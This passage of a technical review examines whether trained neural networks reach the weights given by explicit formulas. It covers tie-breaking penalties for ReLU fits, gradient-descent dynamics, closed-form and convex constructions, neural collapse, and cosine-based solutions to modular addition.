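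### Ties between equally cheap fits

The preference for small weights doesn't always determine a single function. If we move the last point from (3, 1) to (3, 3), joining the points with straight lines gives σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2), which has a penalty of 2. The function 2σ(x − 1.5) passes through all four points with the same penalty but has only one knot. Any weighted average of the two functions also fits the points with a penalty of 2. Ties like this arise when the slope changes in the same direction at two neighbouring points, because a gradual change in slope has the same penalty as a sudden one of the same size.

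Savarese and colleagues saw such a tie in trained networks. They fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using squared loss and a very small penalty on the weights. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed visibly different functions. In these runs the theory correctly predicted the cost but couldn't predict which function training would find.

Small changes in the penalty can break the tie. Many training programs penalize biases along with the other weights, so a slope change of size c at knot t adds c√(1 + t²) to the penalty. In the example with the tie, the function with one knot now has a slightly smaller penalty (2√3.25, or about 3.61) than joining the dots (√2 + √5, or about 3.65). *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) reports a general result by Boursier and Flammarion: if the penalty includes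 biases and the network can add a straight line without penalty, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is unique and needs at most n − 1 units for n data points.

Another option is to raise the size of each slope change to a power p below 1 before adding them up. With p = ½, two changes of 1 give a total of 2, but one change of 2 gives only 1.41. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) turns this preference for few knots into a training objective whose best solutions use as few units as possible. Having several outputs can also break ties. Each slope change is then a list of numbers, one for each output, and *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) proves that an extra knot between two data points increases the penalty unless the neighbouring slope changes point in the same direction. They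 rarely do when the outputs have little to do with each other, so joining the dots is usually the only best solution.

These results describe what minimizes a loss with a penalty, and the answer depends on details such as whether the penalty includes the biases. They don't show that gradient descent finds that minimum. Plain squared loss has no penalty, so A and B are equally good by that measure.

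### When gradient descent joins the dots

Even without a penalty, training often finds the simpler fit. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points whose heights alternate between 1 and 0. With small starting weights, the result was usually straight lines joining neighbouring points. With larger starting weights, the same network produced an arbitrary-looking curve through the points. To isolate the effect of the weights' size, they multiplied one random draw of starting weights by factors from 0.8 down to 0.2. The curve changed gradually, and at factors of 0.1 and below it consisted of straight pieces.

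Their explanation divides training into two phases. When all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so its errors stay nearly constant for a while. During this time, the direction in which training pulls each unit depends only on the errors at the data points where the unit is active and on the sign of its output weight. Units that match in both respects turn toward the same direction before any of them is large enough to affect the output, so their knots line up while the loss hardly changes. In the second phase, the aligned units grow and the loss falls.

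Maennel and colleagues proved that as the starting weights and the learning rate shrink to zero, the final function comes from a finite list that depends on the data but not on the number of units. For K points on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 knots. They also trained networks on samples from a W-shaped function with five pieces, and the knots lined up at the function's bends however many samples they used. This helps explain the kind of grouping in Huang's one-input networks, although Huang's starting weights, between −1 and 1, were not tiny.

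Large starting weights give curves because they barely move during training, so the knots are practically fixed and training mostly adjusts the output weights. For a model that is linear in its weights, gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A single slope change of 1 adds 1 to that sum, but ten changes of 0.1 add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Minimizing the sum therefore spreads a bend over many knots and rounds off A's corners. Liang and colleagues review the research on this "lazy" or "kernel" regime, in which training also minimizes a norm, but a different one from the total slope change.

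Starting weights can be too small as well. Suppose we raise our four points by 1, to (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). All the errors at the start are then positive and no input is negative, so units with positive output weights turn until they are active at all four points, and units with negative output weights turn until they are active at none. In the limit as the starting weights go to zero, the network ends up equivalent to a single unit, whose best fit here is the line 0.4x + 0.9. This line misses the points by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Training would then reach neither A nor B, raised by 1, even though both fit perfectly. Maennel and colleagues describe this type of failure and note that small starting weights of realistic size usually avoid it, because some units remain in other positions and can grow later.

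Their idealized model has other limits. They imitated it with a procedure that trains one additional unit at a time, and tested the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The procedure was about as accurate as ordinary training when there were many training examples, but the two differed clearly in accuracy when there were few.

The learning rate also affects whether training finds A or B. Near a minimum, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh in a direction where the loss has curvature h. If ηh is above 2, the distance grows and gradient descent can't settle there. When each unit's input and output weights are equally large, the largest curvature of the average squared error on our four points is between 14 and 18 at A, depending on which side of the knots we measure it, and at least 26 at B. A learning rate of 0.1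 allows curvature up to 20, so training could settle at this version of A but not at this version of B. Rescaling the units changes the curvature, and some rescaled versions of B have a largest curvature below 20, so the learning rate favours A without always excluding B.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) generalizes this connection. It shows that if gradient descent can settle on a solution for a one-input network, that solution's total slope change is limited. The limit applies mainly to the interior of the data. An exact fit to randomly noisy labels has to zigzag, and the paper proves that gradient descent with typical learning rates can't reach such a fit. Training on such data therefore doesn't join the dots, and a theory like Huang's, which defines the training solution as a function interpolating the data, doesn't cover these cases.

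### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The strongest proofs follow training from a random start to the end, but they need special conditions. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) studies one-input networks that sort points into two classes. It proves that if a network with r units determines the correct classes, then with high probability gradient descent with infinitely small steps classifies all the examples correctly and approaches a function with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces. If we treat the heights in our four-point example as class labels, r is 1 and the bound is 99 pieces. This is too loose to be useful for four points, but the bound stays at 99 with a million examples and any number of units in the trained network.

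This theorem requires unusually large starting weights in the hidden layer, growing with the number of examples, so that the knots don't move far before the errors become small. A large start leads to a simple function here but led to arbitrary curves in the experiments of Maennel and colleagues because the losses differ. Squared loss reaches zero at finite weights, so training stops while the starting weights still affect the function. With classification losses such as cross-entropy, the weights keep growing and the influence of the start fades, leaving a tendency toward large margins, meaning correct answers by a wide gap relative to the size of the weights. This tendency also matters for networks trained on modular addition.

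Even this tendency is weaker than the preference for small weights that Savarese and colleagues study. Safran and colleagues stress that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not achieve that margin. They also wrote in 2022 that no comparable guarantee was known for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared loss.

Liang and colleagues now have a result for squared loss, under different conditions. They study a very wide network trained with a penalty on all weights, including biases, and a little random noise added at each step. In the limit of infinite width and training time, the weights settle into a unique distribution that doesn't depend on their starting values. As the noise then goes to zero, the units' weights concentrate along a finite number of directions, however many units there are. In an experiment with 1,000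 hidden units and two inputs, the weights gathered along a few directions during training.

For networks with one input, earlier work by Shevchenko and colleagues, on which Liang and colleagues build, shows that training produces at most three knots between neighbouring data points. That would allow nine knots between the first and last of our four points, so the limit alone doesn't single out A. But the penalty, with biases included, is smaller for A (about 3.65) than for B (about 8.08). As the noise vanishes, training in this setting approaches the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, so with a weak enough penalty it will end up close to A rather than B.

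Exact results are much narrower for ordinary networks, which have a limited number of units, start from random weights and often train without a penalty. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete formula for the solution that gradient descent on squared loss reaches, but only under certain conditions, for networks of one or two units and data with very many inputs. Unlike in linear models, the solution depends on which training examples keep a unit active. The general question of when a training algorithm reaches the solutions that the optimality results identify is largely open, according to Liang and colleagues.

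## Can good weights be computed directly from the training data?

Huang's construction starts from a known function, but usually only training data are available. For a network without hidden layers, linear regression gives the best weights. If the columns of a matrix X hold the training inputs and the columns of Y hold the correct outputs, the squared error of WX is smallest at W = YX⁺. X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which stands in for the inverse and exists for every matrix. *Gradient-Free Learning Based on the Kernel and the Range Space* (Toh, Lin and colleagues, 2018) proves that if several weight matrices reach this smallest error, the formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

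The formula no longer applies when the network has a hidden layer of ReLUs, because the output doesn't depend linearly on all the weights. To calculate weights for such networks, researchers have to assume something about the data, fix some weights in advance, or change the problem.

### Weights from class averages

In *Geometric Structure of Shallow Neural Networks and Constructive L² Cost Minimization*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023) assume that the inputs of each class form a cluster. Their network sorts inputs of M numbers into Q classes, where Q is at most M, and has one hidden layer of M units. Each class has a target vector, such as (1, 0) or (0, 1). The class averages must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

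The construction has three steps:

- The hidden layer's weights rotate the inputs until the space spanned by the class averages lines up with Q of the coordinate axes.
- A large positive bias keeps those Q coordinates above zero for every training input, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged. A negative bias makes the other units output zero.
- The output layer removes the large bias again and applies the linear map that sends each class average to its target.

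An input at its class average therefore gets exactly the right output, and errors come only from the scatter around the averages. Chen and Muñoz Ewald measure this scatter by δ_P, the largest length of X̄⁺Δx over the training set, where the columns of X̄ are the class averages and Δx is an input minus its class average. They call δ_P a signal-to-noise ratio, but it grows with the noise, so it is a noise-to-signal ratio. They prove that the smallest possible loss, measured as a root-mean-square error, is at most ‖Y‖·δ_P, where the columns of Y are now the targets and ‖Y‖ is the largest factor by which Y can stretch a vector.

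For example, let class 1 consist of (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0), and class 2 of (0, 0.9) and (0, 1.1), with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). The class averages equal the targets, so the constructed network returns its input unchanged. Every output is off by 0.1, and the loss and the bound are both 0.1.

This network is linear on its training data, since the ReLUs pass the useful coordinates on unchanged and the output layer doesn't use the rest. It therefore can't separate classes that a linear model can't. In XOR, both classes have the average (½, ½), which violates the assumption that the class averages are linearly independent.

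When M equals Q, Chen and Muñoz Ewald replace the output weights with a least-squares solution and describe the result as an exact local minimum, but it isn't a local minimum of the ordinary training loss. In the example, the replacement shrinks the outputs by about 1% and lowers the loss from 0.1 to 0.0995. Their formula determines the output bias from the other weights, so the network computes a linear function with no constant term. Ordinary training also adjusts the output bias, and the best linear function with a constant has a loss of about 0.070. Gradient descent can move toward that function by changing only the output layer.

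Chen and Muñoz Ewald also compared the bound with the losses reached by training. They generated clustered data with ten inputs and 2 to 10 classes, and trained 100 networks from random starting weights for each setting. For the tightest clusters, the bound was close to the average final loss, and some trained networks ended up above it. This supports an existence claim with a guaranteed small loss, but not a match claim, because they compared losses and not weights.

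### Collapsing one class per layer

With more layers, the scatter can disappear completely. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *Geometric Structure of Deep Learning Networks and Construction of Global L² Minimizers*, describe each hidden layer by its truncation map

τ(x) = W⁻¹(σ(Wx + b) − b)

The map τ applies the layer and then undoes its linear part, leaving the effect of the ReLUs, expressed in the original input space. If W is the identity and b = (−1, −1), τ replaces every coordinate below 1 with 1. It sends (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1) both to (1, 1) and leaves (2.1, 3) unchanged. In general, the points where every unit is active form a cone, and τ doesn't move them. It sends every point where all units are off to the tip of the cone.

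Suppose (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1) belong to class 1, and (2.1, 3) and (2.5, 2.6) to class 2. The first layer has already collapsed class 1 to (1, 1). For the second layer, we can choose a cone that opens the other way, with W equal to minus the identity and b = (2, 2.5). Its truncation map lowers the first coordinate to 2 and the second to 2.5 if they are larger. This sends class 2 to (2, 2.5) and leaves (1, 1) alone. A linear output layer can then send the two remaining points to their targets. Written out as an ordinary network, this is:

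- h = σ(x − (1, 1))
- k = σ((1, 1.5) − h)
- outputs −5k₁ + 4k₂ and 1 + 2k₁ − 2k₂

For class 1, h is zero and k is (1, 1.5), so the output is (1, 0). For class 2, k is zero and the output is (0, 1). The loss is zero, and it would stay zero if we added a million more training points to each class in the regions that the layers collapse.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald generalize this to Q classes. The inputs and every layer must have exactly Q dimensions, and the network needs at least Q hidden layers. The class averages must again be linearly independent. Each input must be more than four times closer to its own class average than that average is to the centre of all the averages. For each class, a cone narrower than a half-space, with its tip at the class average, must contain all the other clusters with some margin. Each layer then collapses one class and leaves the others where they are. The loss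 is again zero, which proves that such weights exist and are optimal.

The tip of each cone can move within a certain range without raising the loss, so the minimum is degenerate, meaning that a whole family of weights reaches it. If the tip moves back far enough, the cone contains its own class too, and the layer changes nothing. Each of the Q layers can either collapse its class or leave it unchanged, which gives 2^Q combinations. Chen and Muñoz Ewald state that all of these except the one with zero loss are degenerate local minima, which would make 2^Q − 1 of them, or 1,023 for ten classes.

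This count is too high. Suppose the network collapses only the first of two classes, and the second class consists of four points at distance r above, below, left and right of their average. If the collapsed point is at distance d from that average, the best output layer leaves a squared loss of r²/(d² + r²), with both classes weighted equally. A small change in the first layer's bias can increase d and lower the loss, so this isn't a local minimum. The published formula doesn't account for this change because it uses the original class averages even for a class that the network has moved. The combination in which no layer collapses anything does give a local minimum, provided that the output layer computes the best linear fit with a constant term. Small changes to the weights then leave every unit active at every training input, so the network can't do better than a linear fit.

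In later work, Chen and Muñoz Ewald replaced the tight clusters with a weaker condition, sequential linear separability. It must be possible to order the classes so that one flat boundary separates the first class from all the others, another separates the second class from the remaining classes and the point to which the first has collapsed, and so on. Long parallel stripes satisfy this condition although they aren't compact clusters. XOR doesn't, because no straight line separates its two classes, even though a network with two hidden ReLUs can compute it.

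### Dividing the input space with discriminant analysis

A class doesn't have to form a single cluster in the design of Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design*. They first describe each class as a mixture of Gaussian "blobs", clouds of points with a bell-shaped density. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, gives a formula for the best boundary between two blobs with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The boundary is w·x + b = 0 with

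w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

If both blobs are equally common, b puts the boundary through the midpoint between their averages.

The first hidden layer contains two ReLUs for each boundary, one active on each side. Each unit in the next layer represents one region between the boundaries. Its incoming weights are 1 from the units on its own side of each boundary and −1,000 from the units on the other side, so it outputs zero almost everywhere outside its region. The output layer connects each region's unit to the class that has most of the training points there. For XOR with one blob in each quadrant, this takes two boundaries, four units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. At the point (2, 3), the unit for the upper right quadrant outputs 2 + 3 = 5. The unit for the upper left quadrant receives 3 − 2,000 and outputs zero.

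Lin and colleagues compared the designed networks with same-sized networks that they trained by back-propagation for 50 passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each network classified correctly. The figures for random starts are averages over five runs. The last four datasets contain real measurements.

| Dataset | Formula only | Training from the formula's weights | Training from random weights |
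|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with four blobs | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Three blobs | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Nine blobs, 27 boundaries | 88.6 | 71.1 | 85.8 |
| Nine blobs, 4 boundaries | 88.8 | 88.6 | 81.4 |
| Circle and ring, 4 blobs for the ring | 87.3 | 86.5 | 82.8 |
| Circle and ring, 16 blobs for the ring | 80.5 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Two crescents | 91.3 | 91.3 | 87.6 |
| Four crescents | 95.4 | 87.0 | 84.0 |
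| Iris flowers | 98.3 | – | 64.7 |
| Wines | 94.4 | – | 79.7 |
| Breast cancer | 94.3 | – | 97.0 |
| Diabetes | 73.9 | – | 75.5 |

The formula did better than training from random weights on eight of the twelve. This comparison favours the formula, because the formula also determined the size of the networks. On Iris, the trained networks had hidden layers of only four and three units, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 points between runs. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network was too small for back-propagation to find a good solution. Even simple linear classifiers are usually right more than 90% of the time on Iris, so the 64.7% reflects a failure of training in a very narrow network.

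The results support the claim that good weights can be computed directly, since weights from this formula often classify well, but they don't show that these weights are optimal. When training with cross-entropy loss started from the formula's weights, it moved away from them on several datasets, with better results on one and much worse results on others. Training from random weights also produced networks that didn't match the formula's. On the nine blobs, their boundaries were smooth and didn't follow the arrangement of the blobs, and on the four crescents, they missed the concave shape.

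### Least squares, one layer at a time

The method in *Analytic Network Learning* (Toh, 2018) makes no assumption about clusters, but it needs an activation function f that can be inverted, such as a variant of softplus (a smoothed ReLU). A network with two layers of weights has the output f(f(XW₁)W₂), where the rows of X are now the inputs. The rows of Y are the correct outputs. To find W₁ by least squares, we need W₂ so that we can work backwards from Y to the values that the hidden layer should have. But to find W₂ by least squares, we first need W₁ to calculate the hidden layer.

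Toh breaks the circle with a random matrix R in place of W₂:

W₁ = X⁺f⁻¹(f⁻¹(Y)R⁺)

W₂ = [f(XW₁)]⁺f⁻¹(Y)

Only the first step needs R. The second step calculates the real W₂. Deeper networks work the same way, with a random matrix for each later layer. Every choice of random matrices gives a different solution, so there are infinitely many, as Toh points out.

Only the last step guarantees anything about the final output. W₂ is the best choice for the transformed targets f⁻¹(Y) given the hidden layer, but a different W₁ might have allowed a better fit. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, the last layer can usually fit every example exactly, almost regardless of the weights before it. This shows that weights that fit the data exist, and that the computed weights are optimal, since their training loss is zero.

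A network with zero training loss can still be very inaccurate between the training points. Toh fitted a two-layer network with eight hidden units to eight points on the curve sin(2x)/(2x). The sum of squared errors was about 10⁻¹⁹ on those points, but about 135,000 on 721 closely spaced test points, where the curve never rises above 0.55. Making the random matrix ten times smaller reduced the test error to about 111 but raised the training error to 0.0115. The random matrix therefore strongly affects the resulting function, although it doesn't appear in the finished network.

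Toh also tested the method on 41 real datasets. The calculated two-layer networks averaged 82.03% accuracy, compared with 82.36% for conventionally trained networks, and the calculation was at least ten times faster than training. The two kinds of network had different activation functions, and Toh chose their sizes separately. For one dataset on liver disorders, the calculated network had 500 hidden units and the trained one had two. Networks of such different sizes can't have matching weights, so similar accuracy isn't evidence that they solve the problem in the same way.

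Tomic, Matos-Carvalho and Beko (2024), in *A Closed-form Solution for Weight Optimization in Fully-connected Feed-forward Neural Networks*, use least squares to fit the weights, working backwards from the output layer. They start from random weights, calculate the output each hidden unit would need for the final answer to be right, and fit the unit's incoming weights to those values. For classification, they need to repeat this a few times. They report that the method is competitive with gradient methods in accuracy and runs about 20 times faster.

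### A formula from counts

In *Reducing the Need for Backpropagation and Discovering Better Optima with Explicit Optimizations*, Williams and Zhao (2023) went beyond these accuracy comparisons by continuing to train from calculated weights and asking whether training from random weights leads to the same solution. Their main example is a small, single-layer language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the K tokens before it. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

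The formula uses a table of counts in which F_ji is the number of times that token j appeared among the K tokens before token i. The weight from j to i is

U_ji = log F_ji − ((K − 1)/K)·log(Σ_d F_di)

When K is 1, the second term vanishes and the weight is the logarithm of a count. Softmax then returns the frequency with which i followed j in the training data. No other probabilities give a lower cross-entropy loss, so the formula is exactly optimal in this case.

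For larger K, the model adds the weights from all K preceding tokens. The score for token i is the sum of K log-counts minus (K − 1) times the logarithm of a total proportional to how often i occurs. Up to a constant, this is the naive Bayes score. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats the preceding tokens as independent of each other once the next token is known. Tokens in real text aren't independent in this way, so the formula is only an approximation for K above 1.

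Williams and Zhao tested it on ten million tokens of text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table gives perplexities on the training data. Training lasted 32 passes. The model in the last row has separate weights for each of the four positions.

| Model | Formula only | Training from random weights | Training from the formula's weights |
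|---|---|---|---|
| One preceding token | 85.4 | 51.4 | 40.1 |
| Sum of four preceding tokens | 144.0 | 60.7 | 53.8 |
| Four preceding tokens, separate weights | 40.3 | 24.6 | 20.7 |

Further training more than halves the perplexity in the first row, although Williams and Zhao conclude that it improves on the formula only marginally. This large a gain is surprising because the formula should be optimal for one preceding token. Williams and Zhao slightly blur the inputs to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the formula is no longer exact, but it isn't clear that this explains such a large gap.

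The paper also says that randomly started weights "iteratively optimize towards the explicit solution". It bases this claim on performance and doesn't compare the weights themselves. The performance results support the claim only weakly, because every random start in the table ended with a perplexity far below the formula's.

The claim that back-propagation alone can't reach the better optima is wrong for these models. The cross-entropy loss of a single softmax layer is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one. The difference between 51.4 and 40.1 therefore shows that training from random weights hadn't finished. The formula provided a useful starting point, but both runs were approaching the same minimum loss.

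The results for handwritten digits are similar. A single layer with weights from the formula classified 82.9% of the test images correctly. Training from random weights reached 91.7%, and training from the formula's weights reached 92.6% with about a quarter as many passes. The starting point mattered more with two layers, where the loss is no longer convex. Training then reached 75.6% from random weights and 92.9% from the formula's weights.

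### An exact optimum from a convex problem

The loss of a network with one hidden ReLU layer isn't convex, but *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) shows that solving a different, convex problem gives the network's best weights. The loss is half the squared error plus β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. This sum includes the biases, which are treated as weights on a constant input.

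The method relies on the fact that a ReLU is either on or off at each training input. A finite training set allows only a finite number of on-off patterns, and a unit with a fixed pattern acts linearly on the training data. Pilanci and Ergen give each pattern i two vectors, vᵢ for units with positive output weights and wᵢ for units with negative ones, and minimize

½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β·Σᵢ(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

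The rows of X are the inputs, y lists the correct outputs, and Dᵢ keeps the inputs where pattern i is on and sets the others to zero. Constraints require each vector to produce its pattern. A nonzero solution vector v becomes a unit with input weights v/√‖v‖ and output weight √‖v‖.

Suppose, for example, that a network has no biases, the correct output is 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1, and β is 0.1. A unit can be on at one of these inputs but not at both, so we can solve for each output separately. At x = 1, the output v that minimizes ½(v − 2)² + 0.1v is 1.9. The same calculation at x = −1 gives 0.9. The best network therefore computes 1.9σ(x) + 0.9σ(−x), and no training run with this penalty can end at a lower loss.

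*The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2022) describes all the optimal networks. Each comes from a solution of the convex problem, possibly after splitting units into several copies and reordering them. This is because, if two units have the same on-off pattern and output weights of the same sign, we can merge them without changing any output on the training data. Merging lowers the penalty unless their input weights already point in the same direction, so such units in an optimal network share a knot and a side, like the "equivalent units" that Huang noticed. This doesn't explain Huang's networks directly, because Huang trained them without a penalty.

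This is a complete optimality claim, since it covers every best set of weights. It also applies to training, because Wang and colleagues show that the points where gradient descent can stop correspond to optima of a smaller convex problem that includes only some of the patterns. If a run lacks a pattern that the best network needs, it can stop at a worse solution. The convex problem doesn't determine which patterns a random start will end up with, so it doesn't establish a dynamics claim.

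The full problem quickly becomes impractical to solve. For n training inputs whose matrix has rank r, the number of patterns can be as large as about 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, this bound is above 10²⁵. Solving larger problems requires using only a sample of the patterns, so the solution is no longer guaranteed to be an exact optimum.

### Do trained classifiers collapse their classes?

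The constructions from clustered data suggest something to look for in trained networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho looked at the last hidden layer of image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They trained three standard network designs on seven datasets and continued after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. Four changes took place together, which they named neural collapse:

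- The outputs of the last hidden layer for images of the same class moved toward their class average, until there was almost no scatter.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With three classes, the angles are 120 degrees.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came to agree with choosing the nearest class average.

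Chen and Muñoz Ewald's deep construction has the first of these properties exactly, because it turns each class into a single point. It also assigns each input to the nearest class point, although its measure of distance depends on the data. In Lin and colleagues' network, by contrast, a region's unit responds more strongly to points further from the boundaries, so points in the same class stay scattered.

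The construction doesn't guarantee equal angles, because the output layer can send any linearly independent class points to their targets with zero squared loss. Equal angles require a further criterion, such as a penalty on large weights. Theorists have studied this in the "unconstrained features model", which treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as numbers that can be chosen freely. With a penalty on both these numbers and the output weights, the best solutions show neural collapse. Han, Papyan and Donoho later observed neural collapse in networks trained with squared loss too, so it doesn't depend on cross-entropy.

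Trained networks also collapse the classes differently from the construction, which handles one class per layer and leaves the others untouched. *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2023) measured the scatter within classes relative to the distance between them at each layer of trained networks, and found that this ratio fell by roughly the same factor from one layer to the next. Removing the scatter of one class per layer would instead lower the ratio by roughly the same amount each time, at least for classes with similar scatter, and bring it to zero after the last class.

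Neural collapse makes the assumptions of the one-layer construction more realistic. Chen and Muñoz Ewald suggest applying the construction to the last layers of a deep network, where the inputs come from earlier layers. If those layers have gathered each class into a tight cluster, δ_P is small and weights calculated from the class averages will be nearly optimal. But the difficult part of the classification then happens in the earlier layers, whose weights come from gradient descent.

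## Does training on modular addition arrive at the weights a formula gives?

Researchers have mostly compared calculated and trained classifiers by their loss or accuracy, but on modular addition they have compared the weights themselves. The task is to add two whole numbers n and m, each from 0 to p − 1, and keep the remainder after division by p, written (n + m) mod p. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2.

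The network has 2p inputs, one for each possible value of n and one for each possible value of m. For any pair of numbers, one input in each group is 1 and the rest are 0. The p outputs are scores for the possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The inputs don't indicate that 3 comes after 2, and there are no digits to carry. A network can memorize the training examples without finding a rule, so researchers usually hold back part of the p × p addition table for testing.

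### A formula made of cosines

Each hidden unit has p weights for the first number, p for the second and p output weights. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, makes each of these lists a cosine wave:

- from the first number n: cos(2πkn/p + α)
- from the second number m: cos(2πkm/p + β)
- to the answer q: cos(2πkq/p + γ)

The whole number k is the unit's frequency, and the phases α, β and γ shift the waves sideways. Gromov picks α and β at random for each unit and sets γ = α + β. The hidden units square their totals instead of applying a ReLU, and the network has no biases.

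To see why this works, call the three angles A, B and C. The unit adds (cos A + cos B)²·cos C to the score of q. Expanding the square gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Multiplying by cos C then turns each cosine into a sum of two. For example, cos(A + B)·cos C equals ½cos(A + B − C) + ½cos(A + B + C). The table lists all the resulting terms, with the phase left in each when γ = α + β.

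| Term | Remaining phase |
|---|---|
| ½cos(A + B − C) | 0 |
| ½cos(A + B + C) | 2α + 2β |
| ½cos(A − B + C) | 2α |
| ½cos(A − B − C) | −2β |
| ¼cos(2A − C) | α − β |
| ¼cos(2B − C) | β − α |
| ¼cos(2A + C) | 3α + β |
| ¼cos(2B + C) | α + 3β |
| cos C | α + β |

Only the top term, ½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), does not depend on a unit's phases, and it is largest when q is the right answer. If many units share a frequency but have different random phases, their top terms add up while the other terms largely cancel.

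With random phases, the stray terms cancel well only in a wide network. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, showed that when p is odd, six units per frequency can cancel them exactly. For example, three units can have α = β = 0°, 120° and 240°. Their stray terms then cancel, except for the two that contain α − β, because α − β is zero in all three units. The other three units have the same values of α, but their values of β are 180° higher. This reverses the sign of the two remaining terms, so these terms cancel across the six units.

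For p = 5 there are two frequencies, so this takes 12 hidden units. The six top terms for each frequency add up to 3cos(2πk(n + m − q)/5). Dividing by 3 gives these scores for 3 + 4:

| Answer q | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

For any odd p, the score summed over all frequencies is (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every other answer. If p is prime, a single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but often by a small margin. With p = 97 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With all 48 frequencies, the right answer scores 48 and every other answer scores −½.

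These weights are also optimal under Tian's loss, which is the squared error after removing any amount the network adds equally to all p scores. The six-unit construction has zero loss by this measure.

### Comparing trained weights with the formula

Gromov trained networks with squared activations using plain gradient descent on squared loss, with no penalty on large weights. In one run on 49% of the table, the network fitted the training examples long before it got the remaining sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking.

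Gromov tracked the weights during training with the inverse participation ratio. Any list of weights is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each one. A wave's share is its squared strength divided by the sum of all the squared strengths, and the ratio is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1/K for K equally strong waves and 0.82 for two waves with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so a high ratio means that a few waves dominate. In Gromov's networks, the average ratio rose slowly at first and much faster around the time test accuracy jumped. It levelled off somewhat below the value for the formula's weights, which Gromov attributes to remaining noise.

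A high ratio shows only that the input weights are wave-like. A network whose weights are perfect cosines could still give wrong answers if the phases were wrong. Gromov also measured α + β − γ for every unit and found values clustered around zero, as the formula requires. They clustered more tightly in networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

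Trained networks needed fewer hidden units to reach 100% test accuracy than networks with the formula's random phases. Gromov attributes this to training's ability to adjust the phases together so that the stray terms cancel more completely.

Training also succeeded on functions where Gromov's formula fails or where he had no formula. For (n + m)² mod p, the formula needs a modular square root, and most squares have two. The formula uses only one, so it gets about half the answers right. The trained network's activations showed both roots. We can repair the formula by summing the output weights for the two roots. Gromov had no formula for n × m mod p, but networks learned that function too.

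Tian's comparison was stricter because it checked whole groups of units. Tian builds these groups by a kind of multiplication that combines every unit in one small group with every unit in another and adds their phases. A stray term cancels in the product if it cancels in either small group. The six-unit group above is the product of a trio and a pair. The trio cancels every stray term except those with α − β, which the pair cancels.

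There is also a four-unit group, made from two pairs. It leaves one extra term, cos C, which adds an amount to each answer's score that doesn't depend on the inputs. A modified six-unit group at one frequency can correct these amounts for all the other frequencies, so a whole network can work with just 2p units.

Tian trained networks with 512 hidden units on 90% of the modular addition table, using Adam with weight decay. For each frequency in a trained network, a search program looked for small groups whose product gives the trained weights. About 95% of the four- and six-unit groups factored, with an error of about 0.04 relative to weights of size around 1. The table shows the forms the factorable groups took, as percentages.

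| p | Four units | Six units, modified | Six units, basic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47.1 | 11.3 | 39.8 | 1.8 |
| 71 | 72.6 | 4.0 | 21.1 | 2.3 |
| 127 | 83.0 | 2.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 |

For p = 127 there are 63 frequencies, so 2.3% is between one and two modified groups per network, and the theory requires one. This is strong evidence that the trained weights match the formula's, although the 95% is a share of groups, not networks. If 5% of groups don't factor, a network with 63 groups will have about three such groups.

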